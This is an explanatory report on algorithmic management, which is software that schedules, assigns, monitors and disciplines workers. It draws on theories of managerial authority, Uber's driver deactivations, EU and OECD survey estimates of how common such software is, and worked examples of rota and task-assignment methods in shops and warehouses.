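# How quickly AI systems will take on managerial authority over human workers

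## What managerial authority is and how software comes to hold it

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to instruct, monitor, evaluate and discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of human managers. Ride-hailing and delivery companies built their businesses on it in the 2010s. It now also reaches employees in warehouses, shops, call centres and offices, where software may draw up the rota, assign tasks, time them and turn the timings into a score. The definition covers both a time clock and a program that dismisses people, so any estimate of how quickly software is taking over management depends on some ideas about authority, most of which predate the software.

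### Authority at work

Managerial authority is the accepted right to tell a worker what to do, to judge the work, and to reward or punish. The classic account of that acceptance is *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), in which the American social scientist Herbert Simon asked when two rational people would prefer an employment contract to a sales contract. Under a sales contract the buyer pays a fixed price for a fixed task, as a shop owner pays a window cleaner. Under an employment contract the worker takes a wage and agrees to do whichever task the employer later picks. This lets a shop owner hire an assistant on Monday and wait until Thursday to decide whether she needs help that day at the till or unloading a lorry.

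The assistant runs a risk, because once he has signed, the owner can pick the tasks that suit her best even if they are the ones he likes least. The economists Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe Simon's problem as a trade-off between flexibility and employer moral hazard, here the employer's temptation to misuse a power after the worker has granted it. Simon's solution was for the worker to accept instructions only within a range agreed in advance, his "area of acceptance". For example, the assistant will stack whichever aisle the owner names, but he will not clean her house. Employment suits both of them when she is unsure what she will need and he does not much mind which of the agreed tasks she chooses.

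Under this account, a program can make the choice instead of a person. If the owner installs a program that chooses the aisle, and the assistant goes there, he has accepted the program's choice as the owner's. It is much less clear whether he ever agreed to have his walk between the shelves timed to the second.

Simon's employer both holds the right to choose and does the choosing. In large organisations, one person may hold the right while another in effect makes the choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which often lies with whoever has the information. In the paper's model, a subordinate studies the options and recommends one. His boss can always overrule him, and she chooses how much effort to spend studying the options herself.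 If she learns enough, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she approves his proposal, since a blind choice of her own could easily be worse. This is sensible as long as his interests are not too far from hers, but it gives him real authority without any change in the rules. Overload and urgency both increase the subordinate's real authority. The paper gives the example of outside members of a thesis jury who do nothing until the thesis arrives, and who by then have little choice but to pass it.

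Much of this still applies if software takes the subordinate's place. A supervisor with eighty warehouse staff cannot take in all the data from a system that logs every scan they make. But in the model, a main reason for a boss to give up control is that a subordinate tries harder to find good projects when he expects to be left alone, and this reason doesn't apply to software. That leaves the gap in information and the question of whether the targets that the firm or its supplier built into the software match what the supervisor would want.

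Software cannot hold formal authority in any legal sense, because the employer remains the party to the contract. It can acquire real authority if a manager who still has the final say stops exercising it, or if the firm lets the software's output trigger consequences for workers without a manager's involvement.

### Four functions, often without AI

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of employers, defines algorithmic management as the use of software to fully or partially automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. The software "may include" AI but doesn't have to.

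Researchers divide those tasks in several ways. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, covers half a dozen typologies. The most widely cited, by Kellogg and colleagues (2020), divides the tasks into direction, evaluation and discipline. The OECD sorts fifteen uses of algorithmic management into instruction, monitoring and evaluation, and counts both sanctions for poor work and leaderboards as evaluation.

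For questions of authority it is better to keep four functions apart:

- **Instruct:** set schedules, allocate tasks or clients, and explain how to do the work.
- **Monitor:** log hours, speed, location, the tone of phone calls or signs of fatigue.
- **Evaluate:** turn those logs into a judgement, such as a rating, a rank or a missed target.
- **Discipline:** attach a consequence, which may be a bonus as well as a warning, fewer shifts or dismissal.

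A firm can monitor everything its workers do without disciplining any of them, and a low score does a worker no harm until it leads to a penalty. A scheme that treats discipline as part of evaluation therefore obscures the step that matters most to the worker.

Much of the software that does these things is simple. Riso and colleagues distinguish rule-based systems, which follow "if-then" instructions, from systems that find patterns in large amounts of data and use them to make predictions. A program that adds a point to a worker's record for every late arrival is rule-based. One that forecasts how many cashiers a shop will need on Saturday may well have learned from past sales. The EU's AI Act reserves the term "AI system" for software that infers its outputs with some autonomy, so plain rules fall outside it, however much they affect workers. Outsiders can usually audit rule-based systems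 more easily, which is an advantage for workers.

Riso and colleagues expect that, among fully automated systems, the more complex ones are more likely to use AI, because no person is there to deal with complications. That seems right for complex decisions, but some of the harshest management decisions follow simple written rules, which can call for dismissing a worker after a third infraction. A firm can automate such a decision without better AI. Better AI matters more where a fair decision depends on context, such as a bus strike or a sick child.

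### Four degrees of delegation

Managers can delegate a task to software in four degrees: the software records, recommends, decides unless a person objects, or decides alone. "Decides" means only that the output takes effect without anyone's approval. This scale shows where control passes from the manager to the software. The literature's usual distinction between partial automation, in which software assists a manager, and full automation, in which it replaces one, is too coarse to show this.

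Suppose a warehouse worker whose shift starts at six badges in at 6:07, 6:12 and 6:04 on three mornings in one month. The firm's policy allows a written warning for three late arrivals.

If the software only records, the time clock stores the three entries. Her supervisor may or may not look at them. If he does, he may remember that the buses were on strike that week, and either speak to her privately or let it pass.

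If the software recommends, it counts the entries, compares the total with the policy and puts a draft warning on the supervisor's screen. The worker receives nothing until the supervisor presses "send".

If the software decides unless a person objects, it sends the worker the same draft warning at five o'clock on Friday unless her manager cancels it first. If he is on holiday that week, she gets the warning.

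If the software decides alone, it issues the warning at 6:04 that morning, as soon as the worker badges in late for the third time, and may also remove her from the overtime list. Nobody at the firm looks at the case unless she complains.

The code that counts to three can be identical in all of these versions, but they produce different results when the supervisor does nothing. The worker goes unpunished if the software only records or recommends, but she gets a warning if it decides, even if he could have objected.

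Real authority can move earlier than that, though. A supervisor who receives thirty drafts every Friday and sends them all is rubber-stamping them, as Aghion and Tirole describe, even if the firm's documents accurately describe the software as only making recommendations. Another supervisor might cancel half of the automatic warnings and so keep a good deal of control. The degree of delegation describes how the firm has set up the decision, not how people use that set-up. EU lawmakers considered this problem when they wrote the 2024 Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps and websites. Its rules cover systems that "take or support" decisions. Riso and colleagues interpret this wording as helping to stop companies from escaping the rules by adding a person who merely approves what the software decides.

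The degree can also differ between functions for the same worker on the same day. In the late-arrival example above, software may have set the six o'clock start without anyone's approval, even in a firm where only a person can issue a warning.

### From the stopwatch to the app

Managers were moving parts of their authority into procedures and machines long before they had computers. In the late nineteenth century the American engineer Frederick Taylor broke factory jobs into separate motions, timed each one with a stopwatch, and used the results to set the method and the daily quota. This moved decisions about how to work from workers and foremen to a planning office. On Ford's moving assembly line, introduced in 1913, the speed of the line set the pace of work, so no foreman had to keep telling workers how fast to go.

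Call centres brought the same ideas to service work in the later twentieth century. Switching equipment sent each caller to the next free agent and logged the length of every call and every pause between calls. Instruction and monitoring were by then largely automatic, but a supervisor still listened to a sample of calls, judged them and decided what to do about a slow agent. Riso and colleagues trace present systems directly to Taylor's principles. They consider the scale and scope new, made possible by cheap computing and abundant digital data and extended during the pandemic, when firms wanted to supervise people at home.

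Lee, Kusbit and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines* (2015), for which they interviewed 21 drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. The term covers software that takes on managerial functions, together with the institutional arrangements around it. They noted that a few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. Their opening paragraph also lists subway engineers, warehouse workers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery staff as people whose work algorithms already allocated, optimised or evaluated. The platforms differed in running all four functions through one app, with hardly any supervisors in between. In conventional workplaces, as Riso and colleagues describe them, the software more often supports existing managers, and people oversee it more closely.

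### What a platform's software decides

In the mid-2010s, an Uber driver's working day consisted largely of responding to the app. When a ride request appeared, he had about 15 seconds to accept it. Uber said the request went to the closest driver, though Lee and colleagues learned that ratings and log-in time could also play a part. For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) spent nine months studying drivers' forums and interviewed seven drivers. They found that the app did not show him the destination or the fare before he accepted. It shaded the areas on a map where prices were currently high, to draw him there. After each trip the passenger rated him out of five stars, and the app updated his acceptance and cancellation rates. Uber expected him to accept a high share of requests, such as 80% or 90%, and to cancel few. If his figures fell short, he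 risked "deactivation", meaning suspension or permanent removal from the app.

Uber treated drivers as independent contractors, each free to take or refuse a ride, which in Simon's terms is close to a series of sales contracts. But drivers who refused too many rides could lose access to the platform, which made them less free to refuse. One driver whom Rosenblat and Stark interviewed asked how the company could call a trip his choice and then penalise him for declining it. Uber also offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly income if they accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip every hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of it. Rosenblat and Stark concluded that such guarantees worked as a way of scheduling shifts. Although the drivers had not agreed to an area of acceptance as employees do, the software extended the company's authority over them through a series of incentives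 and thresholds.

Uber (2026) gives a more detailed account in its current privacy notice for drivers and couriers, which describes algorithms that match them with customers based on location, destination, traffic and past trips, and that calculate their earnings. In some cities drivers can now see the fare before they accept a trip. Uber occasionally requires a selfie through the app to check that the account holder is the person driving. Phone data on speeding or harsh braking can lead to a safety message or to deactivation. Uber says that when automated checks flag a driver's licence or photo as suspect, its staff examine the documents before any deactivation, and the driver can appeal.

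So software decides matching and pay alone, but only makes a recommendation when a document looks suspect. Uber and the Dutch data protection authority disagree about whether people were involved in other deactivations. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents from 2018 to 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a complete absence of human intervention when Uber suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivation, said it removed 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and said it would appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The dispute is only about the degree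 of delegation, since nobody contests that software scored the drivers.

Sanctions also range from warnings to automatic removal for falling below a performance threshold on platforms for remote freelancers such as software developers, teachers and translators, according to Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026). *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026), based on interviews in India with 16 gig workers and 21 executives, industry figures and worker advocates, describes systems that can trigger termination after a set number of infractions, with no clear way to appeal. One worker received a penalty for not wearing the company T-shirt despite having sent in a selfie wearing it. The sample is small, but it bears on Simon's idea of acceptance, because workers were following instructions they believed a person had chosen. When asked who decided on their orders and pay, they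 named a supervisor, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore".

### Why "how quickly" needs a function and a degree

One company's software can set pay on its own, pass doubtful documents to staff and end up in litigation over who removed a driver, so no single date can mark when software took over the management of its workforce. The same is true of ordinary employers, though the way algorithmic management is measured makes this harder to see. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) counts employees as subject to algorithmic management if computer programs monitor their performance, allocate their tasks or schedule their work. This definition does not cover discipline. Even among the three uses it does cover, the shares differ, from 17% of workers for monitoring to 10% for working hours in Eurofound's *A new world of work*. A worker who reports that a program allocates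 tasks may also have a manager who approves each allocation or one who never looks.

Four functions and four degrees make sixteen combinations, and each can spread at its own pace. Factories were already using punch clocks to record when people arrived in the 1890s, before there were computers. Software that dismisses an employee with no person involved needs to be no more technically advanced than today's timekeeping software, but it faces obstacles from labour law, unions and managers who would rather keep the decision. A forecast that "AI will manage most workers by 2030" could therefore prove correct for timekeeping and completely wrong for dismissal.

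## How many workers and firms are affected today

Published estimates of how common algorithmic management is range from 14.5% to 90%, even though both figures come from data collected in 2024. Almost none of this spread is due to chance. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different thresholds for counting an answer as a yes, and because some ask workers about their own jobs, which measures exposure, while others ask managers which tools the firm has, which measures adoption. In the EU, the two most detailed surveys of workers indicate that software monitors performance, allocates tasks or sets hours for between a tenth and a quarter of workers, depending on the function and the question. A much larger share of firms has one or more relevant tools, at least if a time clock counts as one.

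### What workers report

*European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (Eurofound, 2025) describes face-to-face interviews with 36,644 workers in 35 countries, more than 27,000 of them in the EU. In Eurofound's October 2026 analysis of the survey, 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% said one allocates their tasks and 10% said one determines when they have to work. Eurofound's earlier figures of 17%, 16% and 10% are slightly lower because they include the self-employed. Both sets of figures count only people who said a program does these things to a large extent or to some extent.

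A second survey, AIM-WORK, reached more than 70,000 workers in all 27 EU member states, according to the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025). The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it in 2024 and 2025. The centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that algorithmic systems automatically set the rota or shifts of 24% of workers and assign tasks to 21%. The claim that algorithms manage about a quarter of EU workers comes from the 24% figure, which covers only scheduling.

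The two surveys report similar shares for tasks (18% and 21%) but very different shares for hours (10% and 24%). Wording may explain much of the gap in hours. Eurofound asked whether a program *determines* when people have to work, while the Joint Research Centre counted the automatic allocation of shifts. A nurse whose ward manager approves a computer-made rota could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second. Because neither survey asked directly about approval, the share of EU workers whose hours are set by software without a manager's approval could be anywhere from 10% to 24%, or lower.

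Monitoring is more common than either, if defined broadly. In AIM-WORK, 37% of workers have an employer that tracks their hours automatically, and 36% use cards that log when they enter, leave or move around. More intrusive methods are rarer. Cameras monitor the activities of 14% of workers, about the same share have their internet use monitored, and every other method affects roughly 10% or fewer. Eurofound's 19% does not conflict with the 37%, because it refers to monitoring of performance, not hours.

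The Joint Research Centre also sorts workers by how far digital systems organise their jobs. It finds that 39% use no digital tools or use them without any monitoring or algorithmic management, while 2% are under strong forms of both. Many people in the large middle group are probably only monitored, although the brief describes that group, and two smaller ones beside it, as having at least one form of monitoring and one form of algorithmic management. Together with the top 2%, these three groups would put 60% of EU workers under algorithmic management, which is hard to reconcile with 24% for schedules, 21% for tasks and much lower shares for everything else.

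Special Eurobarometer 554, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), reported a higher figure because it asked a broader question. It surveyed about 26,000 people across the EU in April and May 2024, and asked those who had jobs whether their workplace used digital technologies for hiring, task allocation, scheduling, monitoring, performance assessment or safety. Of those workers, 51.3% reported such use. That total would include a cashier whose employer screens job applications with software, even if no software influences her shifts.

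The figure can be higher still, depending on which sectors a survey covers. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) and Nordic think tanks surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland for *Computer in command* (2024). In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. This is useful evidence about those sectors, but it doesn't represent the Nordic workforce as a whole.

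### What firms report

The highest figures come from an OECD survey of mid-level managers in 6,047 firms with at least 20 employees, carried out between June and August 2024. A firm counted as an adopter if a manager said it used software for at least one of fifteen listed purposes. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports adoption rates of 90% in the United States, 40% in Japan and an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The 79% figure is sometimes cited as a rate for Europe or the EU, but the survey covered no other European countries.

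| Share of firms with at least one tool to… | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

American and European firms differ more in how many of the tools they use than in whether they use any (90% against 79%). More than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools, and very few reported fewer than eight. European firms typically had three to five, and most Japanese adopters had one type. It is a little odd that hardly any American firm seems to have bought only part of the range. Firms there may buy management software in large bundles, or managers may have said yes to the whole list after saying yes to the first few items. None of the worker surveys described above covers the United States, so they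 can't be used to check the managers' answers or to convert 90% of firms into a share of the American workforce.

The OECD's definition takes in software that merely collects data about workers without processing it. In the terms of the four degrees of delegation, recording is enough. The OECD itself attributes its high rates to the breadth of this definition, and the individual tools bear it out. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, list them for the four European countries. Software tracks working time in 44% of firms and the completion of work in 40%. It tracks the speed of work in 15%, location in 12%, the content or tone of conversations in 6% and fatigue in 5%. (They also put European adoption of basic monitoring tools at 33%. That cannot be the share of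 firms with at least one such tool, given the 44% for working time alone, and the OECD's own figure is 67%.)

At the low end of the estimates, De Micheli and colleagues calculate that 14.5% of EU establishments use algorithmic management. Their figure comes from ESENER, a survey of workplace risks by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. Between May and October 2024, interviewers spoke to the person who knew most about health and safety at each of 41,458 establishments with five or more employees, in the EU and three neighbouring countries. They asked about machines, systems or computers that automatically allocate tasks, working time or shifts, and about systems that monitor workers' performance or behaviour.

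The most recent survey of firms, the Commission's Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, found that 42% of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies use AI or algorithmic management. Because this figure covers either kind of use, it doesn't show how many firms use the tools to manage workers. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that the most common application among these users, at 47%, was customer service, which need not involve managing anybody. It also reports that 36% of users monitored performance and productivity and 30% used the tools for logistics, planning and staff scheduling, or about 15% and 13% of all firms surveyed. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites the 42% and the 36% side by side, so a reader could easily mistake the second for a share of all firms.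 Most users called their use limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. A further 21% of firms planned to adopt the tools.

*1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reports on a study by the Lithuanian firm Visionary Analytics for the Commission, which found that a quarter of European workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make. The match with AIM-WORK's 24% is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of workers, not workplaces. A photo caption in the same article gives the OECD's figure of eight in ten companies, but the article doesn't explain why the two figures differ.

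### Germany in four surveys

De Micheli and colleagues compare the four 2024 surveys country by country. In Germany, 38.1% of workers were under algorithmic management according to the EWCS and 47.5% according to the Eurobarometer. The share of employers using it was 16.5% in ESENER and 78% in the OECD's survey. The EWCS interviewed roughly a thousand people in Germany, so a figure like 38% has a margin of error of about three percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more because the sample is clustered. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the two employer figures.

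Accurate surveys can produce very different adoption rates depending on what they count. In a hypothetical town with ten firms, nine employ ten workers each and one employs 910. Only the large firm uses scheduling software, and only for the 300 people in its warehouse. A survey of firms will find that 10% have adopted the software. If a survey asks workers whether software sets their own hours, 30% will say yes. If it asks whether their employer uses such software, 91% will say yes, provided they all know about it. The German figures from ESENER, the EWCS and the Eurobarometer follow the same order, probably because larger employers adopt such tools more often but rarely apply them to everyone.

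This account doesn't explain the OECD's 78%, which is also a share of firms. The OECD's exclusion of firms with fewer than 20 employees can't fully explain the gap with ESENER, because even among large establishments, ESENER finds only 28% using algorithmic management, and in the OECD's own data, large and small German firms hardly differ. De Micheli and colleagues attribute the gap to the OECD's broader question. This is convincing, because the 44% of European firms that track working time by software are already three times ESENER's total for all forms of algorithmic management. The choice of respondent may also contribute, since a line manager uses the rota program every week, while a health and safety officer may never think of it as a system that allocates shifts.

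The OECD's rate is less informative about authority than the other rate, because it counts firms that use nothing more than an electronic time sheet. It does show that most German firms with 20 or more employees have the equipment in place.

The surveys do not rank countries in even roughly the same order, so they must differ in more than the breadth of what they count.

| Share (%) | Workers, EWCS | Workers, Eurobarometer | Establishments, ESENER | Firms, OECD |
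|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 42.3 | 51.3 | 14.5 | – |
| Germany | 38.1 | 47.5 | 16.5 | 78 |
| Denmark | 70.1 | 47.0 | 17.6 | – |
| Netherlands | 65.9 | 41.3 | 10.7 | – |
| Finland | 41.7 | 69.1 | 31.2 | – |
| Romania | 41.9 | 68.8 | 14.6 | – |
| Italy | 47.3 | 52.8 | 7.7 | 76 |
| Greece | 27.2 | 36.1 | 6.0 | – |

The surveys rank countries differently. Denmark comes first in the EWCS but below the EU average in the Eurobarometer, and the Netherlands drops from second to near the bottom. Finland leads in both the Eurobarometer and ESENER but is unremarkable in the EWCS. Only Greece ranks similarly in all three, close to last. AIM-WORK has a different order again, with Spain, Poland, Ireland and Romania at the top. In AIM-WORK, 40% of Polish workers receive their tasks automatically, about the same share as report any of the three practices in the EWCS (39.4%).

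The Joint Research Centre suggests that digitalisation, flexible labour markets and cultural values might explain why its four leading countries rank highest. That seems premature, because other surveys rank different countries highest. Translation could matter as much. The EWCS alone used 49 language versions, and a phrase like "computer program" may suggest a payroll system in one language and a robot in another. De Micheli and colleagues conclude that the surveys can't support a clear benchmark for the EU. Comparisons between individual countries call for even more caution.

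### How one survey gave both 19% and 42%

The 42.3% in the table comes from the same interviews as Eurofound's 19%, 18% and 10%. De Micheli and colleagues combined the three EWCS questions on monitoring, tasks and hours into a single indicator of exposure. If a worker counts as exposed when at least one of the three applies, the total should be higher than any single share, but 42.3% is too high.

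Eurofound's three shares for employees add up to 47%. That would be the total if no employee had more than one of the three. If everyone with a program setting their hours or tasks also had one monitoring them, the total would be 19%. Between these extremes lies the case in which the three practices fall on employees independently of one another, like separate throws of dice. The share with at least one is then

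1 − (0.81 × 0.82 × 0.90) ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

The real share should be lower than this, because the practices tend to occur together. According to Eurofound, monitoring and task allocation are both most common in financial services, at 35% and 34% of workers. Transport has the most automated scheduling, at 18%, and is above average on the other two. The 42.3% figure could be right on Eurofound's way of counting only if working under one kind of software made a person less likely to work under another. The gap is wider with the figures for all workers, including the self-employed, where assuming the practices are independent gives only 37%.

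The estimates most likely differ because they use different thresholds for counting someone as exposed. Eurofound leaves out people who gave an answer weaker than "to some extent", and De Micheli and colleagues probably counted them. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but other results support it. In Eurofound's analysis, managers and professionals report lower levels of algorithmic management than clerks, technicians and machine operators. In the Parliament study, managers (47%) and professionals (45%) are both above the EU average. A looser threshold would raise their figures by including people who work at a computer all day and feel that a program slightly shapes their work. The Parliament study also finds 34% exposure in education, where Eurofound describes all three practices as comparatively uncommon.

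Eurofound also reports that 26% of workers say a program decides some elements of their work. About 26% is a more believable estimate of the share of workers managed substantially by software than 42.3%, which is better read as the share who notice any influence at all. The Parliament study's projection that exposure will rise to 55.5% starts from the broader count.

### Which functions, jobs and firms

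Employers use management software most often to record work, less often to direct it, and least often to judge it. In AIM-WORK, 37% of workers have their hours monitored, 24% have their shifts allocated automatically, and 21% have their tasks allocated automatically. Much lower shares are subject to automatic rewards, benchmarks and customer ratings. The OECD finds a similar order among European firms, where tools that evaluate workers are about half as common as tools that instruct or monitor them, and tools that punish poor work are rarer than those that reward good work.

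Differences between sectors are large and, unlike the country rankings, fairly stable from one survey to the next. Eurofound finds the highest levels in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage, and the lowest in education, agriculture and mining, and construction. De Micheli and colleagues, who use a looser count, put exposure at 69% in financial services, 56% in transport, 45% in industry, 39% in commerce and hospitality, 30% in construction and 24% in agriculture. Regulation may explain part of the difference. Eurofound points out that the need to comply with rules can drive adoption in financial services and transport, so some of the monitoring there may exist to keep records for regulators.

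AIM-WORK also finds that sectors differ in how they use software to manage workers, as well as how much. Software that directs work, by allocating shifts, tasks or instructions, is most common in transport, with high levels in health and manufacturing. Software that evaluates workers is most common in finance, retail and wholesale, hotels and restaurants, and information technology. Location tracking is typical of transport, mining, energy, construction and manufacturing, while tracking of keystrokes, calls and emails is found mainly in offices. A construction worker may therefore have his van tracked by GPS but take all his instructions from a foreman.

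Clerical workers are the most exposed to algorithmic management in the Parliament study, at 55%, followed by technicians at 49%. The figure is 35% for service and sales workers and 25% for people in elementary occupations, a category that includes cleaners and labourers. Exposure is also higher among highly educated workers than among the least educated (46% against 28%), and higher among full-time than part-time staff. This differs from the usual picture, in which algorithms mainly manage low-paid workers, though the study's loose threshold exaggerates the difference. AIM-WORK, which does not use that threshold, also finds that clerks are the most likely to be evaluated automatically, but that industrial operators are the most likely to be directed automatically. It too finds little automatic direction among elementary workers, whose jobs often produce little data for software to use.

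Exposure rises with employer size. De Micheli and colleagues find that 31% of employees are exposed in firms with fewer than 10 people, 41% in small firms, 47% in medium-sized firms and 53% in firms with more than 250. Exposure rises from 21% to 55% in France and ranges from 23% to 46% in Germany, but in the Netherlands it falls slightly, from 69% in the smallest firms to 63% in the largest. In ESENER, 13% of the smallest establishments and 28% of the largest use algorithmic management. Employer size probably also explains why 47% of workers with a union or safety representative are exposed, compared with 32% of those without, since large workplaces are more likely to have both representatives and software.

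### Almost nobody has asked the same question twice

Each of these figures describes a single point in time. Measuring growth requires asking the same kind of respondent the same question at two dates, and researchers have rarely done this for algorithmic management.

Eurofound's *EWCS 2024* (2025) describes the survey's questions on digitalisation as new in that edition, so earlier editions provide no baseline. Eurofound is preparing the next edition for 2030, but its results may not be directly comparable with those from 2024. Because Eurofound was preparing to give up face-to-face interviews, Hadler, Lenzner and colleagues (2022), in *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, tested an online version that people fill in themselves and examined whether the two formats give comparable answers. If the format changes between editions, some of any apparent growth could come from people answering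 differently online than they would to an interviewer.

The other surveys are in much the same position:

- **AIM-WORK** has had one full round. The Joint Research Centre ran an exploratory survey in Germany and Spain in 2022–2023, which might allow a comparison for those two countries where the questions match. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) call AIM-WORK the first dataset to provide detailed information on several such practices in all 27 member states, and blame the thin evidence on a lack of large, comparable and representative data.
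- **The OECD** presents its survey as the first representative cross-country data from employers. It has data for 2024 only.
- **ESENER** is the best hope for a trend among employers, as EU-OSHA also ran it in 2019. A comparison is sound only for questions whose wording stayed the same.
- **The Flash Eurobarometer** of 2026 asked about AI and algorithmic management together, so its 42% has no counterpart in the surveys of 2024.

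Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, regularly asks firms with ten or more employees whether they use any AI technology. In a policy note, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC 2026) cites a rise from 8% in 2023 to around 20% in 2024/25. That is very fast growth, but it doesn't measure the spread of algorithmic management. The count includes firms that only use a chatbot to draft advertisements, so it could rise this much without any change in who sets workers' shifts. It also leaves out firms that dismiss people by a simple points rule but use no AI.

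Figures from different surveys do not form a reliable trend, because the surveys differ in their questions and their firms. ESENER's figure for 2024 was 14.5% and the Flash Eurobarometer's for 2026 was 42%, but the share of firms in the later survey that used the tools to monitor performance was about 15%. A change of definition can therefore produce much of the apparent near tripling. The closeness of 14.5% and 15% is not evidence of stagnation either, since those figures also come from different surveys.

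Sample size is a smaller obstacle. With 27,000 interviews, chance would shift an EU-wide share of 19% by only about half a percentage point, or perhaps one point given how Eurofound selects its respondents. In a single country with a thousand interviews, the share would have to differ by at least three or four points between two rounds before anyone could be confident it had changed. If monitoring spreads by even one point a year, the increase should be detectable in the 2030 edition. But two rounds would show only the average speed. At least three are needed to tell whether the spread is accelerating or levelling off, and at Eurofound's present interval the third would come in about 2036.

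## Assigning tasks and setting shifts

Software that instructs workers mostly decides when they work and which tasks they do. The methods for both are much the same, but firms have delegated the two decisions to software to different degrees. In some warehouses, software chooses each worker's next task without anyone's approval, whereas a manager usually still reviews rotas and often changes them.

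### From forecast to rota

Scheduling software starts with a forecast. A supermarket's program might take sales from past Saturdays, adjust them for the season, and predict 240 customers at the tills between five and six o'clock. It then calculates how many cashiers the shop needs, which is six if each can serve 40 customers an hour.

Next, the program turns these hourly needs into shifts that people can work. The shop may need six cashiers from five to seven but only three before and after, and its contracts may rule out shifts of less than four hours. To cover the peak, it has to pay three extra cashiers for two quieter hours as well, when they will be idle unless it can give them other work, such as filling shelves. Finally, the program assigns named people to the shifts, within constraints such as their availability, skills and legal minimum rest.

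Workday, a maker of personnel software, describes much the same sequence for its own product, which also scores each finished schedule for overall quality. Managers can edit the forecast by hand and review the staffing numbers before they generate the schedule, according to *Forecast Labor Demand*, a page of Workday's 2026 manual. They can also multiply a forecast to allow for a special event.

A rota made on Monday will be partly wrong by Saturday. If a cashier calls in sick or rain keeps customers away, the software can repeat the last steps with new figures and move workers between the shelves and the tills. In a large warehouse, the software revises assignments continuously because new orders arrive all day.

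### Three workers, three tasks

Matching people to tasks requires an estimate of how much time, money or effort each possible pairing would take. Suppose a small warehouse has three jobs to do before opening, and its records show how many minutes each worker usually takes to do each job.

| Minutes | Unload the lorry | Pick orders | Pack parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Ben | 35 | 70 | 60 |
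| Carla | 45 | 60 | 55 |

If Ana picks, Ben unloads the lorry and Carla packs, the three jobs take 40 + 35 + 55 = 130 minutes of work in all. A supervisor in a hurry might send Ana to unload because she is the fastest at it, but the total would then be at least 30 + 60 + 60 = 150 minutes, with Carla picking and Ben packing. Ben unloads nearly as quickly as Ana but picks much more slowly, so Ana saves more time by picking.

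In symbols, let *c*<sub>ij</sub> be the cost of giving task *j* to worker *i*, and let *x*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the worker gets the task and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the values of *x* that minimise

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *c*<sub>ij</sub> *x*<sub>ij</sub>

on condition that each worker gets one task and each task gets one worker. With three workers there are only six assignments to compare, but with ten there are 3,628,800. In 1955 the American mathematician Harold Kuhn published a procedure, the Hungarian method, that finds the cheapest assignment without listing them all. Rotas are harder, because one shift affects another: whether Ana can open the shop on Sunday depends on whether she closed it on Saturday. Scheduling programs therefore often settle for a very good rota instead of the best one.

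The program uses only what someone has entered in the table or the constraints. Suppose Ben has hurt his back. If a manager enters this, the program rules out every assignment in which he unloads. The best remaining assignment has Ana picking, Ben packing and Carla unloading, and takes 145 minutes, 15 more than when Ben unloads. If nobody enters it, the program has Ben unload the lorry every morning, because that keeps the total lowest. The total also doesn't show who does the heavy or dull work, or how often.

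Simple rules can also leave out relevant details. *Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024), a joint study by the European Commission and the International Labour Organization (ILO), describes a South African warehouse where an app stops workers from scanning more than 50 parcels into a cage. If the parcels are small, the cage may still be half empty at that limit, but the workers can't overrule the app.

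### Directed picking in warehouses

Warehouse picking suits this method well because every shelf and item has a barcode and every scan shows where a worker is. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) gives the most detailed account from workers, based on two years of research that began in 2020. Cheon and Erickson followed online communities of Amazon warehouse staff and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. People who join such communities may be unhappier than their colleagues, but they have little reason to misdescribe how a scanner works.

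A picker at Amazon logs in by scanning her badge. The software then assigns her a "pick path", a sequence of places to visit, without a manager's approval. At each stop she scans the container she is filling, the shelf and the item. Amazon also uses these scans to calculate the hourly rate on which it judges her.

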